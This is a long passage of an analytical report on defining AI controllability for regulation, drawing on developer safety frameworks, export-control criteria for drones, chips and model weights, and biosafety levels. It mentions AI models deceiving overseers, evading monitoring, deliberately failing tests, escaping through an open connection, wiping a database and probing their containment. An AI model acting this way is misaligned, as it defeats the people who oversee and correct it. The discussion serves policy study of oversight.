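xAI did not stick to the limit anyway. A week after publishing an earlier framework that contained it, the company announced the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI gave two reasons for considering the risk low. The model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses, and xAI expected people to use it for agentic coding and not as a general assistant. If weakness is enough to make a model safe, the honesty test adds little. The other reason is worse, because an agent that runs code has more ways to escape control than a chatbot does. The critic makes a similar point, and the incidents of July 2026 have since borne it out.

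xAI also came closer to controllability in the December framework, where it described training its models to have "values conducive to controllability", such as obeying an instruction hierarchy (a ranking of whose instructions take precedence). A tester could measure how often a model follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict, but xAI set no pass mark.

### What remains of AI Safety Levels

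Anthropic's thresholds used to trigger AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name inspired by laboratories' biosafety levels. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. ASL initially referred to both the safeguards and the models that needed them, but since October 2024 it has referred only to the safeguards.

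The current policy still uses ASLs to describe existing safeguards. For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against people who want to build chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, as well as measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. For more capable future models, Anthropic decided that a specific list of controls was "overly rigid". The policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk without specifying how.

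ASLs were therefore never a scale of controllability. The early policy did have a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is closely related to whether people can still shut a model down. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation, because it had concluded that the level of ability it originally considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It said the threshold had partly been a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were.

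Anthropic also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. Both decisions are reasonable for a company that can revise its policy at will, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. A legislature can't work at that pace, and if it did, developers could not know in advance how the law would classify their systems.

### A model that can't resist

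Google is the most explicit about why a low level of ability should be reassuring. It deems a model below every threshold acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Applied to control, this argument from inability runs as follows:

1. A model can escape human control only if it has certain abilities, such as deceiving its overseers or evading their monitoring.
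2. Tests show that this model lacks those abilities.
3. Therefore, people can control it.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to know a model's goals, which are much harder to determine than its capabilities. It also holds across many settings. For example, a model that can't write working code won't copy itself to another server, no matter who prompts it or how much they want it to. If the argument worked in general, a regulator could use capability as a proxy for controllability and would hardly need to test controllability itself.

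The first premise is plausible for deliberate resistance, but people can lose control in other ways. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that somebody had left open, and the coding system that wiped a database didn't need to deceive anyone. A model that is too weak to resist a stop command can still misunderstand what its operator wants, or do damage before anyone thinks to stop it. Its inability to resist shows at most that the operator can stop it, not that the operator can direct or correct it.

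The abilities a model needs to evade control also depend on the safeguards around it. A model needs considerable skill to evade a well-designed monitoring system, but none if the system is switched off. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on a system's setting because they think the role of capabilities and tendencies in loss of control is too poorly understood.

A defender of the argument can claim only that a model without these abilities won't cause a catastrophe by escaping control. This narrower claim is more convincing, since most accidents with weak models are small, but it is less convincing for a weak model that operates a power grid.

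The second premise depends on the tests, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. To bring out a model's abilities, Meta may fine-tune it on relevant tasks and remove its tendency to refuse. Meta also gives agents suitable tools and ample computing power, and checks transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. OpenAI treats the ability it finds in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may reveal more later. But in October 2024, as Anthropic (2026) records on its policy's update page, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models.

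More effort may not solve the problem when the ability being tested is deception. A model that recognises a test and is good at hiding what it can do might deliberately fail. This is not a concern with a model that can barely follow a conversation, but it makes a failed test weaker evidence of inability for the most capable models, which are the ones a law on loss of control would most need to cover.

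Even if both premises are true of some models, nothing follows about the rest. A model that could evade monitoring may never try, or may fail because the monitoring is good. A capability threshold therefore separates models that probably can't resist control from models that may or may not be controllable. That would be a useful first filter, and it would target the danger more directly than a training compute threshold does. But as models improve, fewer will stay below the capability threshold, and a regulator would still need a way to tell which of the others are controllable.

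### Safeguards and tendencies above the threshold

Developers reply that they use other evidence once they can no longer rely on a model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic says the case that a model won't carry out sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it says, the developer should add limits on the model's access, review of the code it writes, monitoring, and evidence that it has no propensity to deceive or sabotage. Google accepts a model above its stealth threshold if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. It also requires adequate security for the weights. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment.

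This is a sensible way to manage risk, and it is the part of the frameworks that comes closest to measuring controllability, because a powerful model under close supervision may well be more controllable than a weaker one that runs unattended.

The reply is less helpful for classification because it has no pass mark. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Anthropic expects different developers to have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Evidence about tendencies is also fragile because a model may behave differently after a small change to its prompt. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard on sabotage but won't guarantee it, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

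Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. A legislator could adopt this by classifying systems by capability and requiring developers of the systems that qualify to provide evidence of control. The EU already does something similar, but it uses training compute instead of capability.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

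In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The threshold is about research, but it also bears on control, because crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

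Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

OpenAI had similar doubts in August, when several days of internal tests and expert assessments led it to announce that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In earlier cases like this, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold even without direct evidence that they had.

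The two decisions concern different abilities, so they don't show that either company is more cautious. But a law with a capability threshold would have to settle what happens when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed it. If developers had to prove that a model was below the threshold, more and more models would be classified as above it by default. If regulators had to prove that a model was above it, they might not be able to until the model had caused harm.

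The law would also have to specify who checks the answer. Under its current policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. It must also obtain one if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and publishes a version of the report without information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. A conclusion that the model is still below the threshold doesn't by itself require a review, although under a law that conclusion would spare the developer the extra duties.

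## What do export controls show about defining a technology by its properties?

For decades, governments have used measurable properties to decide which technologies need an export licence. Their dual-use control lists name civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. In the US, the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List. Until August 2026, the list's entry on drones used control as a measurable property.

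### From a number to a licence

Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and most entries describe items by technical parameters. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, an online copy of the regulations, a signal generator falls under ECCN 3A002 if its maximum frequency exceeds 90 gigahertz. This classification does not depend on who the buyer is.

The main parameters for missiles are range and payload. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 states, is strictest about rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The regime defines range as the greatest distance the vehicle could fly on full tanks, ignoring operational restrictions and the reach of its data link. A drone that could fly 400 kilometres therefore meets the range criterion even if its operator loses radio contact after 50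 kilometres.

Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use, so the same item may need a licence for one country but not for another. Export law therefore classifies the item first and addresses most of the circumstances afterwards.

### Steady flight in a gust of wind

ECCN 9A012 concerns civilian drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight. Until August 2026, it covered any such drone that could fly for at least an hour. A drone that could fly for 30 to 60 minutes was covered only if its maker had designed it to take off and keep "stable controlled flight" in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more.

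This is control in roughly the engineer's sense of holding a course despite disturbances, which is separate from whether an operator could call the drone back. The export rules were also stricter for drones with better control, the opposite of how an AI controllability threshold would work. The Commercial Drone Alliance and Consumer Technology Association (2026) complained that this discouraged engineers from building robust drones for bridge inspections or for rescues in bad weather. Both groups represent the industry, and they named no drone that a company had made less stable, but the incentive they described is real. Imposing heavier duties on AI systems that are hard to control would at least reward developers for improving control.

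A final rule by BIS (2026) removed the gust test on 13 August and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Fox (2026) explains in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* that drones that met the old thresholds had become available worldwide. The problem was therefore that stability no longer distinguished militarily sensitive drones from ordinary ones, not that it was hard to measure.

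Drones that fly for less than three hours remain under the stricter controls if they carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation systems. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, BIS wanted to stop adversaries from buying a cheap drone to get the expensive equipment attached to it. An AI agent's tools could similarly affect its classification, although an operator can connect a new tool to an agent in seconds and without exporting anything.

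Another entry, 9A120, combines autonomy with a dangerous function. It covers drones outside 9A012 that can navigate autonomously or be controlled beyond the operator's sight, if they also have, or were designed to take, an aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres. Such a drone can dust crops, but it could also spread a chemical or biological weapon. Schuett's suggestion to combine several elements in one definition works well here, because neither autonomy nor a spray tank is enough on its own to distinguish the dangerous drones.

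### Making "specially designed" workable

Many entries also cover items "specially designed" for some purpose. The phrase invites disputes about the designer's intent, so BIS adopted a detailed definition in section 772.1 of its regulations, in force since October 2013. It consists of a broad "catch" followed by a list of "releases".

Under the catch, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the entry. The parallel definition in the arms regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the example of an underwater vehicle for divers that can dock with a submarine. Parts, accessories and software are also caught if they are for use in or with a listed item.

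By itself, the second part of the definition would cover every screw in a fighter jet, so it has six releases for parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. One exempts screws, washers, springs and similar small items outright. Another exempts a part if one with the same function and performance, and an equivalent shape and fit, is already in production for an unlisted product. A third exempts parts developed for general purposes, if documents from the time of development prove it.

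For example, a propeller made for a military drone is controlled because it is for use with a listed item. If the same propeller is already in production for an ordinary camera drone, it is released from that control. An official can decide this by comparing the two propellers and checking production records, without asking what anybody intended.

The releases don't apply to complete products. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that the first part of the catch is the entire definition for these products, so their classification depends on the meaning of "peculiarly responsible". The drone industry still finds this too vague. The Commercial Drone Alliance and Consumer Technology Association objected that a change as trivial as an updated user interface could cause a commercial drone to be classified as military. In August, BIS advised exporters to review a drone as a possible military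 aircraft if its maker had added even one feature for a military customer that a civilian version would not have. BIS acknowledged that other capabilities might count too, but Steptoe notes that it declined to elaborate.

A legislator could define "adequately controllable" similarly, with a broad catch and specific releases. But BIS can base releases on things like spare parts and production records because people have sorted such items for decades. People agree much less on which AI agents are obviously harmless.

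### Spyware and the people who look for it

In December 2013, the roughly 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added an entry on "intrusion software". Companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the members wanted to restrict that trade.

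The export controls defined intrusion software by how it works. To qualify, a program had to be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter the normal course of another program so as to run instructions from outside. The controls covered products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not restrict the intrusion software itself, so nobody would break the law by travelling with an infected phone.

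Security researchers pointed out that an ordinary exploit makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and often send them to a company in another country so that it can fix the flaw. Under the new entry, explaining how the exploit worked might count as exporting controlled technology. The entry might also cover the tools companies use to test their own defences, because those tools generate and deliver exploits.

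When BIS proposed rules in 2015 to implement the entry, it received more than 250 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the legal complications. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the US went back to negotiate.

In 2017, the members agreed to replace "operation" and "communication" with the narrower "command and control", and to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also exempted software that only delivers updates, if the system's owner or administrator authorises it. The US put the revised entry into force in 2022, with an exception allowing many of these exports without a licence.

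The exemption for updates is the most instructive change. An automatic updater and spyware can both install outside code on somebody's computer, and a description of the mechanism alone may not be enough to distinguish them. The difference is whether the owner agreed. The drafters started with a property of the software and had to add a relation between the software and a person, whereas controllability is such a relation from the start.

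The current entry also shows the limits of classifying by purpose. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could find and exploit weaknesses without human help. But a general-purpose model that can write exploits is probably not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, however well it writes them.

### Calculating a chip's performance

ECCN 3A090 covers the chips used to train and run AI models. Its main parameter is total processing performance (TPP):

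TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention this counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives. The formula excludes the higher speeds that chip makers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

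Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category.

A second parameter, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 mm², which gives it a density of 6.04. Without this parameter, a company could avoid the TPP threshold by selling several small, efficient chips instead of one large one. As of August 2026, the limits were:

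| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | At least 4,800 | Any |
| 3A090.a | At least 1,600 | At least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | At least 1,600 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Even this entry relies partly on non-technical criteria. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, so two chips with identical performance can fall into different categories.

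### Chips designed to fall below the limits

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The fastest version of the A100 reached that speed. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered them the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer and much faster H100.

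A year later BIS rewrote the entry. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones. Link speed no longer mattered, and the A800 and H800 were now above the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its area of 814 mm² gives it a performance density of 2.9, which is also below the alternative limit of 3.2.

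| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia broke no rules with these designs, and the limits did have some effect. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it far worse for training large models. But it has faster memory than the original H100, and memory often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speeds. Three months later, the government said it would grant such licences.

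BIS had already faced a similar problem with computers. In 2006 it replaced its formula for measuring their performance because the old one had "been unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology", according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula rated cheap off-the-shelf systems too similarly to specialised supercomputers with much greater military value. Even a precise formula can fail in this way if it measures a quantity that no longer matters.

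### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS extended the method to AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same number that California later adopted.

The entry explains how to count operations, using a simple one-layer network. For a layer with N parameters, processing one data point takes 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D data points therefore takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion data points. An inspector with a copy of the weights could determine N but not D, so they would still need the developer's records.

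The counting rule also covered synthetic data, which California's SB 53 doesn't mention. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted as well. This would have made it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by training on a larger model's data, but it would also have made the accounting more complicated.

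Models with published weights were exempt. This makes sense for export control, since a licence requirement can hardly keep a file from a country where anyone can download it. But a rule based on controllability should cover these models, because the developer can't recall the copies.

For the same reason, the entry exempted closed models that were no more advanced than the best open ones. A model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model with the most efficient published methods. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without a new rule. But a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether a model was covered, because someone first had to decide which open model was best "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

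The Department of Commerce never enforced the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A draft rule to rescind parts of it reached the White House in February 2026, but BIS withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, concluded that the control on weights was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it.

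BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*), and the entry on model weights presumably went with it. Even if the entry had survived, it might have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

### What a fixed property makes possible

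The chip and missile parameters do well on four of the six tests for a criterion. They are clear, and manufacturers know in advance where a design will fall. They are also stable across contexts, because their definitions exclude context. For example, a missile's range doesn't depend on its data link, and a drone's endurance is its flight time at sea level with no wind.

Outsiders can also check these properties, at least for physical goods. A factory that exports an advanced chip for another company must presume that the chip belongs in the strictest category, 3A090.a. As of August 2026, it could rebut this presumption with a performance figure from an approved designer, or by attesting that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate that number without trusting its customer, by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits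 per square millimetre. In November, BIS narrowed the options for chips from designers it has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the factory when a chip's category is uncertain, whereas developers' capability thresholds don't specify who bears that burden.

The parameters do much worse on the other two tests, tracking the danger and resisting gaming. The certainty that helps an honest exporter comply also let Nvidia design a chip 1.3% below the limit.

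The first four results depend on range, endurance and TPP being maximums, which controllability is not. A missile's range on full tanks is the furthest it could go, so ignoring the circumstances of its use errs on the side of caution. A regulator could likewise measure how reliably an agent stops for a trained operator in a standard test environment, but the result would not be a worst case. The same agent might stop far less reliably with more tools or a less attentive operator, and ignoring those circumstances would make it look safer than it is.

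Export law also has to take some account of circumstances. A company in China can rent controlled chips in a data centre in another country without anyone shipping a chip to China. The rule of November 2026 therefore requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop these companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. The chips have the same TPP whoever rents them, so to comply, a data centre operator has to find out who its customers are and who owns those customers.

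## Do biosafety levels offer a model for classifying AI?

Biosafety rules are a closer parallel to AI agents than export controls are, because they deal with organisms that can spread without anyone's help, while export controls classify items that stay where people put them. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are named after the biosafety rules. These rules use two scales, though people often picture a single scale from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify organisms, while biosafety levels classify laboratories and the way people work in them.

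### Risk groups

The European Union's *Directive 2000/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), which protects workers, sorts viruses, bacteria and other biological agents into four groups:

| Group | Disease in humans | Spread to the community | Effective prevention or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely | – | – |
| 2 | Possible | Unlikely | Usually available |
| 3 | Severe | Possible | Usually available |
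| 4 | Severe | Possibly a high risk | Usually none |

The last column describes how well people can control the harm, which depends on medicine as well as the organism. This criterion can outweigh the others. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, but the EU puts the virus in group 2, presumably because there is a good vaccine.

Whether an organism meets this criterion can change while the organism stays the same. A vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola virus, approved in 2019, made outbreaks easier to control, although the EU kept the virus in group 4. The answer also varies from place to place. In its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the World Health Organization (WHO) tells laboratories to consider whether treatment is available locally and whether the disease already circulates there. Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues write in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety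 standards* (2018) that the WHO meant each country to draw up its own risk groups for this reason, but many people came to apply risk groups internationally.

For an AI system, the equivalent question is how easily people could repair the damage it might do. If an agent can only delete files that have backups, people can restore them, but if it can publish medical records, people can't make those records private again. A regulator could often judge this from an agent's permissions, without predicting its behavior.

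### Biosafety levels

A level 1 laboratory needs little more than a bench, a sink and basic safety rules. At level 2, staff restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for work that might release infectious droplets. Level 3 adds two sets of self-closing doors and keeps air flowing from the corridor into the laboratory. At level 4, people wear suits with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets through built-in gloves.

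EU law links the two scales by setting minimums, so work with a group 3 agent normally requires at least a level 3 laboratory. But it marks some group 3 agents, such as HIV, with two asterisks because they don't normally infect people through the air, and laboratories may be able to skip some level 3 measures for them.

Ebola virus is in group 4, and growing it requires a level 4 laboratory. Kojima and colleagues write that laboratories have typically kept it in high containment whatever they were doing with it. But the risk varies a lot. As the WHO points out, a vial of infected blood endangers nobody until someone comes into contact with the blood, and a sample is much safer once chemicals have inactivated the virus.

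The EU placed SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in group 3 in June 2020. No vaccine or established treatment existed then, so the last column of the table pointed to group 4, and officials evidently gave more weight to the other criteria. Laboratories that grow the virus must work at level 3, but level 2 is enough for diagnostic tests that don't involve growing it. WHO (2021) notes that people also do rapid tests outside laboratories. The virus is in the same risk group in all three settings, and the procedure determines the safeguards.

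### What an inspector can measure

Inspectors can check much of a laboratory's containment with simple instruments. Engineers keep a level 3 laboratory at a slightly lower pressure than the corridor, so air leaks in rather than out. A common design target is a difference of 12.5 pascals, about one eight-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. An inspector can read the difference off a gauge, or release smoke at the door and watch which way it drifts. The most common type of safety cabinet in the US must draw in air at at least 100 feet per minute, or about half a metre per second.

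Laboratories clean their exhaust air with HEPA filters, which stop at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, close to the size that is hardest to catch. Level 4 laboratories use two filters in a row, so at most 9 in 100 million of these particles get through both (0.0003 × 0.0003). This assumes that both filters are intact and properly sealed, which technicians can check by releasing a harmless aerosol on one side and measuring how much reaches the other.

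US guidelines call for annual tests of level 3 laboratories. Laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous agents must also register with the federal government and renew the registration at least every three years, and the government inspects them.

All this makes containment clear and easy for outsiders to verify, but the WHO cites a review of recent laboratory infections which found that human factors caused most of them, such as needlestick injuries, missing protective equipment and poor training. An inspector could certify every filter and still miss these problems.

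Biosafety officers test some equipment together with the person who uses it. In a fit test, for instance, they may use a particle counter to check whether a respirator seals against the wearer's face. The equivalent for AI might be an unannounced drill that tests whether the staff on duty notice a misbehaving agent and stop it in time.

### The WHO's turn to case-by-case assessment

The 2020 edition of the WHO's manual no longer organises its advice around fixed levels. According to the foreword, these levels had led to the misconception that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. The risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are.

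Kojima and colleagues, who include WHO staff, argued for the change while the revision was under way. They write that the misconception led laboratories to match the numbers without routinely assessing their own risks, and led poorer countries to try to acquire complex facilities they could not afford to run. Technology had also changed since the first edition came out in 1983, the year of the invention of PCR, which lets laboratories detect an organism's genetic material without growing the organism.

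Under the new approach, a laboratory rates how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be. In the manual's example, severe consequences mean a medium risk if exposure is unlikely and a very high risk if it is likely. Most work needs only "core requirements". Riskier work needs "heightened control measures", which the laboratory chooses to suit the danger, and a very small amount needs "maximum containment". These are still tiers of a sort, but the organism alone no longer determines which one applies. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches the old levels 2 and 3 to heightened measures and level 4 to maximum containment.

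The drawback is that two laboratories can do the same work and reach different conclusions. The WHO accepts that results may vary considerably between laboratories and countries, and where national law doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, it leaves that decision to each organisation. A laboratory that is short of money has a reason to accept more risk. The manual warns against this, but the WHO can't enforce the warning. Outside inspection is also harder, because inspectors have to review the laboratory's judgement instead of checking a list of requirements.

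Kojima and colleagues reply that a universal list often demands more than the work requires. They write that there is no evidence that complex containment facilities make routine diagnostics safer. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the facilities add no safety, but the findings on human error suggest that some of the money would be better spent on training. Kojima and colleagues would also put specific safety measures in guidelines or standards, which are easier to revise than legislation.

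The WHO's approach can work partly because it doesn't replace national law. Laboratories must first comply with any mandatory measures, and EU law sets minimum levels. If a legislator copied only the case-by-case assessment for AI, developers would set their own limits, much as they already do in their safety frameworks.

US officials have questioned risk groups in particular. In its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft biosafety policy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked whether the groups are still a useful starting point compared with biosafety levels, especially for genetically modified organisms. A modified virus may not behave like the unmodified virus on the list, just as a fine-tuned model may not behave like the model that a regulator assessed.

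The NIH's current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so whether they cover an organism depends on how it was made. Like training compute, this is an imperfect proxy for risk, because a harmless modified bacterium can fall under the guidelines while a natural pathogen does not. The draft would extend oversight to all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

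### Which experiments are too dangerous?

The US has also changed how it decides which experiments should not happen at all. A policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

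The replacement, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research qualifies if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

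- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The government describes this as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. A 2012 policy had almost the same seven outcomes but applied them to only 15 listed agents and toxins. The new policy covers any biological agent, which it defines broadly enough to include microbes that spoil food. The phrase about societal consequences, the vaguest part of the definition, therefore has to exclude most harmless research.

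Some of the outcomes concern controllability, since people are less able to stop the spread of an organism that resists treatment or evades detection. The policy's test is only whether an experiment would make matters worse, which is easier to judge than whether an organism is controllable enough. A law on AI could similarly test whether a new version of a system is harder to monitor or stop than the last one. But this test would let through a system that was hard to control from the start, and it could miss a long series of small declines in controllability.

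Scientists must classify their own projects and attest to the result in writing. If a project only has the potential to produce one of the outcomes, an independent board must review it before the government can fund it. "Potential" means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The board may audit up to 25% of the attestations that a project doesn't qualify. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

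The wording worries even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories could stop research needed against future outbreaks. Much depends on the guidance for funding agencies and institutions, which was due by mid-November. A list of 15 agents can leave out other dangerous ones, but scientists can check whether an agent is on it.

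The policy treats computer work more leniently. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once they propose to make these agents in a laboratory. The legal boundary is therefore a physical step that people can observe, which an AI agent that works entirely through software may never take.

### Safeguards that match the hazard

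Biosafety's most useful idea for AI is to rate hazards and safeguards separately and then match them. A regulator could rate a model by the worst it might be able to do, and an operating environment by its network access, monitoring and protection against theft. The law would then specify the minimum environment for each class of model. As with SARS-CoV-2, the requirement could also depend on the task. A model that summarises documents without tools needs less containment than the same model looking for security flaws.

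Biosafety levels are a way to work safely with organisms that people cannot direct at all. A law on AI could likewise assume that a model might disobey, and test whether the barriers around it would hold. This test would not measure controllability as such. It would avoid the hard question of what the model is disposed to do, but it would leave out whether operators can correct the model.

The analogy is weaker for rating the hazard. A laboratory that orders a known strain of tuberculosis can look up how it spreads and which drugs work against it. Developers find out during and after training what a new AI model can do, and users may discover more later.

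This is partly a difference of degree, because virologists also face unknown risks. The WHO advises laboratories to treat specimens from an unexplained outbreak as potentially infectious. Under the EU directive, any virus that scientists have isolated in humans but not yet assessed belongs in group 2 or higher, unless a government has proof that it is unlikely to cause disease. US scientists whose federally funded work unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

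An AI law could adopt both a cautious default and a duty to halt, but the default would have to be stricter than group 2. Most newly found viruses are far less dangerous than Ebola, whereas a new frontier model is often more capable than any its developer has tested before. A sensible default would put the new model at least in the class of its most dangerous predecessor.

### A hazard that can look for a way out

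A HEPA filter works as well against Ebola virus as against measles because filtration depends on the size of the particles, not on how dangerous they are. A capable AI model can examine the barriers around it, which a virus can't do even though it evolves. OpenAI's models examined theirs before they reached the internet in 2026.

The arithmetic for two filters then no longer applies. Suppose that each of two software barriers stops 99.97% of a model's attempts to get past it. The chance of getting past both is 9 in 100 million only if the attempts are random and the barriers fail independently. A model can learn from failed attempts, and the same stolen password might open both barriers. The 99.97% figure would also apply only to the model tested, so inspectors would have to repeat the test for each more capable model. The effectiveness of physically disconnecting a computer from every network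 depends less on the model's skill, but somebody still has to read the model's output and decide what to do with it.

Containment also conflicts with the purpose of most AI systems. A virus's escape from a laboratory is an accident, but developers usually train models in order to release them, and customers want agents that can send email, browse the web and run code. Biosafety levels therefore suit training and internal testing much better than products in general use. Once an agent is working in a customer's systems, its safety depends far more on whether the customer can direct, correct and stop it than on containment.

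## How could controllability be measured?

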